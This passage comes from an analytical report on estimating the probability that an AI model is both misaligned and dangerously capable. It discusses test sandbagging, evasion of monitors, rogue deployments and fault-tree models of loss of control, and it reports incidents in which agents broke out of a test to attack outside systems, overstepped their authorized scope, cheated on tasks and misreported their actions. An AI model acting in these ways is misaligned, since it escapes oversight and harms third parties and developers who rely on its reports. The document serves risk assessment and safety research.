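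A developer could make an even larger error by measuring the test's error rate on cooperative models and assuming that the test misses 5 percent of all capable models. It would then put the probability that the model is capable at (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.680, or 2.2 percent. Multiplying by an unchanged P(M) of 0.2 gives 0.44 percent, about a tenth of the true figure.

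The estimate depends heavily on the 50 percent figure, which nobody can measure directly. The estimates below vary that figure and hold the other inputs fixed.

| Capable misaligned models reported as "below threshold" | P(M given C) after the report | Joint probability | Product of the updated P(M) and P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| 20% | 50% | 1.7% | 0.73% |
| 50% | 71% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
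| 72% | 78% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 83% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

Taken together, models that are not both misaligned and capable get a "below threshold" report 72 percent of the time. The report is therefore evidence against the combined state only if capable misaligned models get it less often than that. If their rate is also 72 percent, the report is no evidence either way, and if it is higher, the report raises the probability of the combined state. A developer can claim that the report lowers this probability only by arguing that the rate for capable misaligned models is under 72 percent.

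When the rate is uncertain, only its average affects the joint probability. An analyst who thinks 5 percent and 95 percent equally likely should still arrive at a joint probability of 4.2 percent. A small chance of a very high rate can therefore have a large effect. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the rate is 5 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that every capable misaligned model would hide its ability, should use an average of 14.5 percent. That gives a joint probability of 1.3 percent, nearly three times the 0.44 percent they would get by ignoring the 10 percent chance.

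Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian updating of this kind the natural framework for AI risk, because it lets an analyst combine an expert's prior belief with a new evaluation result. The arithmetic is easy, but the expert has to supply both a prior for the combined state and a judgment about how a capable misaligned model would behave in that test.

### From the combined state to catastrophe

The risk of a catastrophe that passes through the combined state is

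P(M and C) × P(catastrophe given M and C)

where the second term is the conditional catastrophe probability. Murray and colleagues quote a formula of the same shape, which Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for misuse: the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance of harm if they do. An analyst still has to add the risks that never pass through the combined state, such as malfunctions.

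If the probability of catastrophe when both conditions hold is 1 percent, the correct joint probability of 4.2 percent gives a risk of about 1 in 2,400. The two mistaken calculations give about 1 in 7,300 and 1 in 23,000.

But the test result may also change the 1 percent conditional probability of catastrophe. Capable misaligned models that testers fail to detect are probably better at deception than the ones they catch. And a developer who believes that a model is weak will tend to watch it less closely and give it more access. If these two effects raise the conditional probability from 1 percent to 3 percent, the risk roughly doubles, from 0.06 percent (0.06 × 0.01) before the test to 0.13 percent (0.042 × 0.03) after the reassuring report, even though the combined state has become less likely.

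The analyst should therefore estimate the conditional probability of catastrophe for a model that has passed the test and operates with the permissions it gets as a result.

### Evidence about capable models

P(M given C) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it concerns models that may be able to fool whoever is measuring it. One source of evidence is the behavioural audit, in which testers put a model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an audit in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The results gave some evidence that the tested models had no propensity to do so. The institute cautions that its tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

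It also expects more capable models to recognize its test situations more easily. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was already slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing tests from real use in some settings. An audit may therefore provide the least evidence about the models that matter most. Suppose aligned models pass an audit 95 percent of the time. If capable misaligned models pass 40 percent of the time, a pass lowers P(M given C) from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. If they pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 19 percent.

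An analyst also can't treat passing an audit and passing a capability test as independent evidence of safety, because a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the other.

Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, could help because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, which can be deceptive. Suppose an interpretability method flags 60 percent of capable misaligned models, even among those that fooled the capability test, and wrongly flags 10 percent of all other models. In the example, the joint probability was 4.2 percent after the "below threshold" report. If the method doesn't flag the model, that falls to 1.9 percent. A further behavioural test that capable misaligned models pass as often as other models would leave it at 4.2 percent. As with checks for sandbagging, though, researchers would have to measure the 60 percent detection rate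 on models they had deliberately made misaligned, which may be easier to detect.

When analysts can't measure these probabilities, they ask experts. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) gives about a 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete are scheming. This directly estimates something close to P(M given C), the probability of misalignment given dangerous capability, but for models far above any sensible capability threshold. It also covers only scheming, so Greenblatt's probability for misalignment of any kind should be at least as high.

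*Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be*, a forum post, estimates the chance that scheming first emerges at each of four rising levels of capability, assuming that no weaker model was scheming. For developers with essentially nobody who takes safety seriously, the estimates are 18, 50, 70 and 12 percent, which its author describes as "based on vibes". The last estimate, for superhuman models, applies only to the 0.82 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 12 percent, of these developers that would get that far without a schemer. If scheming persists once it has emerged, the chance that these developers' superhuman models are schemers is about 89 percent.

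The probability that a superhuman model is misaligned, P(M given C), lies between those two extremes, since developers might catch and remove some of the earlier schemers. The author notes that deploying schemers makes later ones more likely, partly because the same causes may persist and partly because early schemers could undermine the training of their successors. To estimate the probability of the combined state, an analyst has to ask how likely a model at a given capability level is to be misaligned, whether or not earlier models were schemers.

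Forecasters can answer conditional questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had experts, superforecasters and members of the public assess major risks, often under specified scenarios of AI progress. A panel could use the same format to estimate how likely a model is to be misaligned, given that it can take over a test network unaided. Murray and colleagues collect expert estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing other experts' answers.

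These procedures make the estimates tidier and perhaps less biased, but they can't make up for missing experience. Nobody has much experience of capable misaligned models, and Paté-Cornell thinks experts are generally most useful on the parts of a problem where they have real experience. Touzet and colleagues also warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure.

### Rates from weaker models

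Because there is far more evidence about weak models than capable ones, one could measure how often weak models are misaligned and use that rate for capable ones. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes two opposing views about whether this would work. In Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI with bad values behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that people would otherwise reprogram it or shut it down, and acts on those values once it is strong enough to win. Ben Goertzel doubts that an AI of middling intelligence could sustain this deception. He expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to deceive, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble".

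Good behaviour in moderately capable models is real evidence about their successors if Goertzel is right, but very weak evidence if Bostrom is. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view 90 percent of the weight, partly because the AI of the time could learn to recognize faces but was far from able to outwit people. That confidence is harder to justify now that models have recognized tests and deliberately underperformed on them. Testers caught those models, as Goertzel would have predicted, but they would not know about any they had missed.

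The rate of misalignment among weak models can be a poor estimate of the rate among capable ones, even if no model ever changes its behaviour. According to the forum post, developers who catch a scheming model will quickly do something about it, so scheming should appear at roughly the capability level where models can get away with it. Suppose 20 percent of both weak and capable models are misaligned. Before deployment, developers catch and withdraw 80 percent of the misaligned weak models but only 20 percent of the misaligned capable ones. About 5 percent of the deployed weak models and 17 percent of the deployed capable models are then misaligned. An analyst who applied the weak-model rate to capable models would underestimate their rate of misalignment by a factor of about 3.5.

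Rates of harmful behavior measured in weak models could also overstate the rate in more capable ones. Some weak models may do harmful things because they learned a crude version of what their developers wanted, and a more capable model might learn it properly. Rates from weak models are still useful if an analyst can see how they change with capability across models trained in the same way. Even then, the trend may not continue once models are capable enough to learn to hide their misalignment.

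### Published fault trees

The closest published model of the combined state is a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put an AND gate at the top of the tree, so a catastrophe happens if a superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to take over the world and its actions are unsafe. The first condition is much stricter than a capability threshold because it also requires every attempt at containment to fail, so it includes opportunity as well as capability.

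Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. Where they did not know how the failures of different safety measures combine, they labelled the gates "AND/OR?". Uncertainty about which gate applies can matter more than uncertainty about the inputs. If two measures each fail independently half the time, an AND gate gives a 25 percent chance of overall failure and an OR gate gives 75 percent.

A year later, Baum and colleagues assigned probabilities to the six conditions of a simplified version. For convenience, they set three of the probabilities to 1: that such an AI is possible, that somebody builds it and it improves itself, and that nothing deters it. They estimated the other three by turning Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments into probabilities and weighting each man's view by how plausible they found it.

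| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Product | 51% | 10% | 25% |

Baum and colleagues think 25 percent is likely too high, because it is by no means certain that anyone will build such an AI. They made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and warn that some could be badly off. Since the formula multiplies its inputs, a single input that should have been very low would make the result several orders of magnitude too high.

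They also multiply the figures without accounting for dependence. In the weighted column, the probability is 0.51 for the capability side and 0.55 × 0.905, or 0.50, for the misalignment side. If nothing is known about how the two sides are related, the joint probability could be anywhere from about 1 percent to 50 percent. That range is wider than the fivefold gap between Bostrom and Goertzel.

A less obvious dependence comes from how the experts are weighted. If Baum and colleagues give the two experts equal weight on each question, the product is 26 percent. This assumes that which expert is right about containment is unrelated to which is right about goals. But one expert may understand AI better and be right about both questions. In that case, the probability is the average of 51 and 10 percent, which is 31 percent.

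Baum and colleagues describe one connection between the two conditions. Strict confinement makes it harder for an AI to take over, but it may also cut the AI off from the human contact through which it could learn good values. In an invented example, confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 50 to 30 percent but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 50 to 90 percent. The product rises from 25 to 27 percent, whereas updating only the chance that containment fails would give 15 percent.

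*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a far more precise estimate, with a median of 12.8 percent for loss of control by 2070 and a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent. It lists six threats, including recursive self-improvement, deceptive alignment and malicious misuse. For each threat, it multiplies a starting probability by the chance that every preventive barrier fails, then adds the six results to get the total. Deceptive alignment, for example, has a starting probability of 0.20, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so it contributes 2.7 percentage points.

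The AND gates in this model combine each threat with the failure of its barriers. No gate combines misalignment with capability, and the model treats the two as separate threats that can each cause loss of control. About a fifth of the 12.8 percent total comes from people misusing an aligned AI. The total is therefore not an estimate of the probability that an AI is both misaligned and dangerously capable, or of the risk that arises from that state.

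The narrow interval mostly reflects the assumption that the barriers are independent. The simulation draws every input separately, so high values tend to cancel low ones. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, changing the starting probabilities of all six threats together gives estimates from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, and both ends of that range are outside the 90 percent interval. The estimate would rise further, to about 38 percent with the same central inputs, if the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow. Such failures could plausibly share a cause, because an AI that can deceive its monitors may also be able to fake its way through corrigibility training (training to accept correction).

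The interval also leaves out any doubt about whether these are the right six threats, as well as most of the disagreement among experts. The preprint cites a survey in which estimates ranged from 10 to 80 percent. It acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low, yet presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. That is a mistake, because an interval can only reflect the uncertainty the modeller put in.

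Researchers have handled dependence better in cybersecurity. One tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others. Jackson and colleagues note that such networks can represent dependence that simpler models miss, but that well-calibrated inputs are hard to get from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such a network for cyberattacks, with experts estimating the chance that each stage succeeds, given that the stage before it succeeded. Where one stage needs several techniques, though, it goes back to multiplying their expected success rates. A network for the combined state would need experts to estimate how likely an AI model above the threshold is to be misaligned, and how likely a misaligned model above the threshold is to pass the test. None of these loss-of-control models includes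 either estimate.

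## Applying the definition to assessments and incidents

Two assessments from 2026 considered misalignment and dangerous capability together in real models. METR got inside access to four AI companies and then relied on judgment, while a team led from Tsinghua University used a formula that multiplies test scores. As a third condition, METR considered opportunity, and the Tsinghua team measured how well a model evades monitoring.

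### Rogue deployments at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR study its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report, which came out in May 2026. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so its scope included unreleased models running on a company's own servers.

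METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew its evidence on means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. When agents could easily check their progress, as in rewriting an existing program, they could finish projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

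80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the transcript of a video about the findings, describes a test in which a METR researcher wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring. The company's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that guessed would get between 11 and 21 right about 95 percent of the time on a single pass, and a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent would get about 19, which is within that range. The result is good evidence that the models lack strong strategic judgment, but only weak evidence that they lack even a modest amount.

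A misaligned model would also have a reason to appear worse at stealth than it is. METR had some protection against this because it could read the models' reasoning, and it concluded that none of the companies' best models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In another case, reported by 80,000 Hours, a model got access to the answer key for its task and submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Companies report much lower rates of cheating in their own tests, because cheating becomes this common only on very difficult or impossible tasks. A more capable model might therefore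 cheat less on any given task but just as often on the hardest tasks it gets.

This behaviour matters for rogue deployments because agents often run short of computing power. One model found that its assigned account had no credit left, so it searched online for a free AI service and used that instead. An agent that behaved this way inside an AI company might take computing power nobody had assigned to it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

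The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors can read a model's reasoning but could not read the researcher's private notes, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. The researcher thought that a misaligned model would need to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

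METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which might run about one copy of a frontier model. But the agents lacked the means to make a deployment highly robust. They couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Small and robust deployments correspond to two thresholds for dangerous capability, each defined by the defences a model can overcome. Misaligned models able to start a small deployment were plausibly at work in all four companies in early 2026, but none could keep a deployment going against a company determined to stop it. This higher threshold is the better one for estimating the risk of catastrophe from escape, because a company can switch off a small deployment once it finds it. It is too high for sabotage, because a model in a small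 deployment might plant weaknesses that make later sabotage easier before the company discovers it. The company would probably find and reverse most of these weaknesses, but one it missed could outlast the deployment.

The finding on motive also depends on what counts as misalignment. Cheating to finish a task meets a broad definition, because the developers did not intend it and it can cause harm. It would meet Carlsmith's narrower condition of misaligned power-seeking only if the model also sought power as a means to finishing the task. An agent that takes extra computing resources to complete its work is a borderline case.

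METR said "plausibly" but didn't give a probability. If it had put each of the three conditions at 70 percent, an analyst who didn't know how they were related could say only that the chance of all three is between 10 and 70 percent. METR avoided some of this difficulty by judging the conditions together for the same agents in the same companies, but a risk model still requires a probability.

METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to do so. METR also acknowledged that it pointed out redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. It says that no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. These limits make the report a weak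 basis for comparing companies, which METR tried not to invite. They weaken the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible less, because pressure from the companies would have pushed toward a more reassuring answer.

### A loss-of-control score

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, by Yao Huang and colleagues, uses a formula where METR relied on judgment. The team used 29 tasks to score models from 0 to 1 on 13 traits, then averaged the trait scores within each of three factors.

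| Factor | Traits |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitors |

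The loss-of-control score is M × C × E, the product of a model's scores for motive, capability and evasion. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.096. The 13 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score is predictive, the team built 400 test cases from 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. Each scenario combines one trait from each factor. In one, an agent short of memory on a shared computer might shut down another program and tell the monitor, another AI model, that this was routine. A run counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and the monitor missed it.

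The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. Across model-scenario pairs, with each score calculated from the traits in that scenario, it was 0.57. A straight-line fit on the score therefore accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in failure rates between models and about 32 percent between pairs (the squares of the correlations). The 0.84 is less certain than the 0.57 because it is based on only 13 models. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that interval assumes the models are independent, although five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

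An experiment on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, provides better evidence for keeping motive and capability separate. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reduce self-preservation, bias in favour of AI and sycophancy. Its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32 to 25 percent, while its average score on five tests of ordinary ability barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. A measure based on capability alone would not have shown that the model had become less dangerous in the simulations.

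The study's results also hint that misalignment and capability rise together. Three Qwen models could run with or without extended reasoning. With it, their misaligned-motive scores were 18 to 33 percent higher, and they were generally more capable. If the same holds for other models, multiplying separate estimates of P(M) and P(C) would underestimate the probability of the combined state.

The product M × C × E is an index, however, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17 percent chance of losing control. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 percent of the simulated cases, yet no model scored above 0.17. The score depends on how hard the tasks are. If harder tests halved every model's capability score, every loss-of-control score would also halve, but the correlation with failure rates would stay the same. A high correlation can therefore support a ranking of models but can't show how dangerous any of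 them is.

Multiplying the factors also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, which a capability threshold would prevent. Qwen3-14B, a small older model, did markedly worse than the others at autonomous work and hacking. Its overall score was still similar to that of the much larger MiniMax-M2.5, because the two had different mixtures of motive, capability and evasion. A definition with a threshold could count one of these models and exclude the other. Averaging within the capability factor adds to this problem, because Qwen3-14B's knowledge of weapons raises its score even though it could do little with that knowledge.

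Some of the scenarios prompt the bad behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, an agent that analyses malware is instructed to keep a hidden copy of the sample before destroying it. In another, the agent is given a persona that believes alignment reduces capability. An agent that does what such a prompt suggests has shown that it can do harm and follows bad instructions, but not that it has harmful aims of its own. The failure rate therefore partly measures ability and obedience. It also overlaps with the score that is supposed to predict it, because two of the evasion tasks also have models carry out risky actions and count how often a monitor misses them. Some correlation between the score and the failure rate would be likely even if the theory behind the formula were wrong.

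The framework counts sandbagging as evasion and measures it by comparing a model's results on prompts that do and don't describe a monitored test. But a model that deliberately underperforms has a reason for doing so, which makes sandbagging evidence of motive as well as skill, as are deception and sabotage. The study describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong in situational awareness but much less *willing* to act against monitors, although willingness belongs under motive. Alignment training that changed a model's aims could lower both M and E, and the product would then count one improvement twice.

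Sandbagging can even make a model look safer. Suppose the model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 starts to underperform on tests of dangerous capability, and its capability score falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The sandbagging tests detect this, and its sandbagging score rises by 0.5. Because sandbagging is one of five evasion traits, the evasion score rises by only 0.1, to 0.5. The loss-of-control score therefore falls from 0.096 to 0.060. An analyst should instead use a positive sandbagging result to correct the capability score upward and raise the estimated chance of misalignment.

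METR put little weight on tests of propensity or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment, while Huang and colleagues relied almost entirely on them. METR's approach is better for deciding whether a particular company's models are misaligned, because real incidents show what agents do without a prompt that invites misconduct. Simulations are more useful for comparing many models under the same conditions. Neither assessment gives the probability that a model above a capability threshold is misaligned.

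### Three cases

Three events later in 2026 test whether the four forms of the definition give clear answers.

**The attack on Hugging Face.** In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that there were hundreds of agents.

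The attack is strong evidence that the agents, at least as a group, had autonomy and hacking ability. It is weaker evidence of stealth, because the victim noticed. In the simple fault tree for loss of control, escape requires all three abilities, so the agents may have been below a threshold based on that path, even though they were clearly above one based on hacking alone. They had the opportunity, since the attack succeeded.

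Misalignment is harder to judge. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. They pursued a goal OpenAI had given them, but by means it had not authorized. They were misaligned if the definition covers harmful overreach, but the evidence is not enough to call them misaligned if it requires a hidden aim or a pursuit of lasting power.

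The agents were also being tested, and OpenAI had not released them. If "deployed" means released, the attack does not count under any of the four forms. That would be a serious omission, because an attack on a real company is among the most informative events for a regulator, and a surrogate end state should record near misses of this kind.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests had not accurately disclosed its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

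The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. The model's capability and misalignment seem to have a common cause, since training that rewards persistence could increase both. OpenAI is still investigating, so this explanation is a guess.

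GPT-6.1 Astra was probably above a threshold based on hacking, because its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity and the newer model was generally more capable. The public accounts all rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report and include no failure rates, so outsiders can tell that deception increased but not by how much.

If "deployed" means publicly released, the model never entered the combined state, because OpenAI withheld it. If internal use counts, whether it entered that state depends on whether staff used it in their work before or after the decision to withhold it. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Those versions need separate assessments, because further training could remove the deception or only make it harder to detect.

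The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that involved no live systems. The model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. Such an attack compromises a target through software it relies on. The rate was 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

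A completed attack records ability and willingness in one act, so the increase since GPT-5.6 Sol could reflect a change in either.

This matters because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about alignment, calling the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The invented figures below are consistent with both results.

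| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 97.3% | 29.2% |

On these figures, Astra would be half as willing to attack and still complete more than four times as many attacks. Willingness probably did not fall by this much in AISI's test. AISI found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities than the earlier models, and some of those activities, such as posting misleading comments from fake accounts, require much less skill than a complete attack. More likely, the two tests gave the models different incentives to attack. Ordinary coding tasks seldom give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's test used information from earlier incidents. OpenAI amended the system card six days after publication to say that the absence of observed failures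 does not establish reliability across settings.

If the definition of misalignment covers any situation that a model could plausibly meet, AISI's result deserves considerable weight, though the details of the test are mixed evidence of misalignment. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. Asking for permission is a sign of respect for authority, but treating an automated message as consent looks like a search for an excuse. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, which makes an honest misunderstanding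 less likely.

AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation, and AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI has also had a real incident during cyber testing, in which agents acted without authorization against real people and organizations. In a later post, AISI examined why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. That incident involved a different model, so it doesn't show whether Astra is misaligned, but it weakens the argument that such behaviour occurs only in simulations.

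The evidence of Astra's capability is stronger. In a later AISI test, the model took over a hardened simulated company network in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfiguration gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test was therefore a good measure of hacking and autonomy but not of stealth. OpenAI provides some evidence about stealth. It found that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when instructed to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests also measured ability rather than misalignment, because testers asked for the behaviour.

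### Where the verdicts turn on a word

The table gives a verdict on each case under each form. Words in quotation marks are those that could reverse it.

| Form | Agents that attacked Hugging Face | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | Yes, if overreach is "misaligned" and a test can be "deployed" | Yes, if staff used it and internal use is "deployed" | Probably, if behaviour in a simulation reveals what is "misaligned" |
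| Capability alone | Yes for hacking, if a test can be "deployed"; doubtful if "dangerous capability" requires stealth | Probably, on the same reading of "deployed" | Yes for hacking; probably for stealth |
| Both | Yes, if all three words have their broad meaning | Probably, if staff used it and internal use is "deployed" | Probably |
| Both plus opportunity | The same as for both, because the attack succeeded | Unknown, since it depends on the access that staff gave it | Unclear, because AISI removed a safeguard that the public version has |

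Between zero and three cases are in the combined state, depending on how "deployed" and "misaligned" are defined. If "deployed" means publicly released and "misaligned" includes harmful overreach, only GPT-6 Astra counts. If "deployed" also covers internal use and tests that reach live systems, the Hugging Face agents count too, as does GPT-6.1 Astra if staff used it. If "misaligned" requires the pursuit of long-term power, the published evidence does not show that any of the three is in the combined state.

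The broad reading of "deployed" is better, but it needs a limit. A developer that finds a problem in a sealed test and withholds the model has done what regulators want, and should not end up with the same record as one that released it. A workable rule would count a model as deployed once staff or customers use it, or once it can actually reach systems outside its test. The second condition makes the definition depend a little on opportunity, since a model's reach depends on how well the test is sealed, but without it the definition would leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

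The definition also needs to limit what counts as "misaligned." AISI defines cheating in an evaluation as taking an out-of-scope action, and every model it has tested for cheating has attempted it. If any out-of-scope action were enough, all of those models would count as misaligned, P(M) would be 1, and the combined state would depend only on capability. The definition should require that a model crossed a boundary set by its operators, that doing so could cause serious harm, and that there are signs the model knew about the boundary. Attacking another company's software would qualify, but altering a test to get a better score usually would not.

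An analyst also has to decide how often a model must misbehave to count as misaligned. On AISI's figures, a cutoff of 10 percent of runs would separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, while a cutoff of 1 percent would classify them the same way. But those figures cover only completed attacks, so the less capable model may look better aligned merely because it fails more often. The cutoff should therefore apply to all attempts, including failed ones, and it should be low for heavily used models, where even rare attempts add up.

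## Keeping the definition valid as capabilities rise

As models improve, every new model from the leading developers may eventually pass a fixed capability threshold. P(C), the probability that a new model is above the threshold, then approaches 1, and P(M and C) approaches P(M), the probability that the model is misaligned. For those models, the combined state is then equivalent to misalignment alone.

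In an example with invented numbers, developers release ten models a year, and a fifth of them are misaligned. The models above the threshold fall into two bands. A misaligned model in the lower band has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one in the upper band has a 2 percent chance.

| Year | Models in the lower band | Models in the upper band | Expected models in the combined state | Expected catastrophes |
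|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.0328 |

After the second year the count stops rising, but the risk grows eightfold. The combined state still captures the risk from misaligned models, but the conditional catastrophe probability has risen from 0.2 percent to an average of 1.6 percent, and the count does not reflect that increase.

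A threshold that every model passes no longer separates models from one another. Raising it to the bottom of the upper band could fix this, but the models just above the old threshold are no safer than they were. Excluding them would leave out 29 percent of the risk in year 3, though only 2 percent in year 4.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds it had first outlined in a document that largely dates from 2023. The framework has no level above Critical, so if one model reached Critical for cybersecurity, a successor ten times as good at hacking would get the same label.

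### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A threshold also needs a test that still shows which side of it a model is on. METR has published the clearest example of a test reaching its limit. The test measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

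METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length. In simplified form, the curve is

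P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore half an hour.

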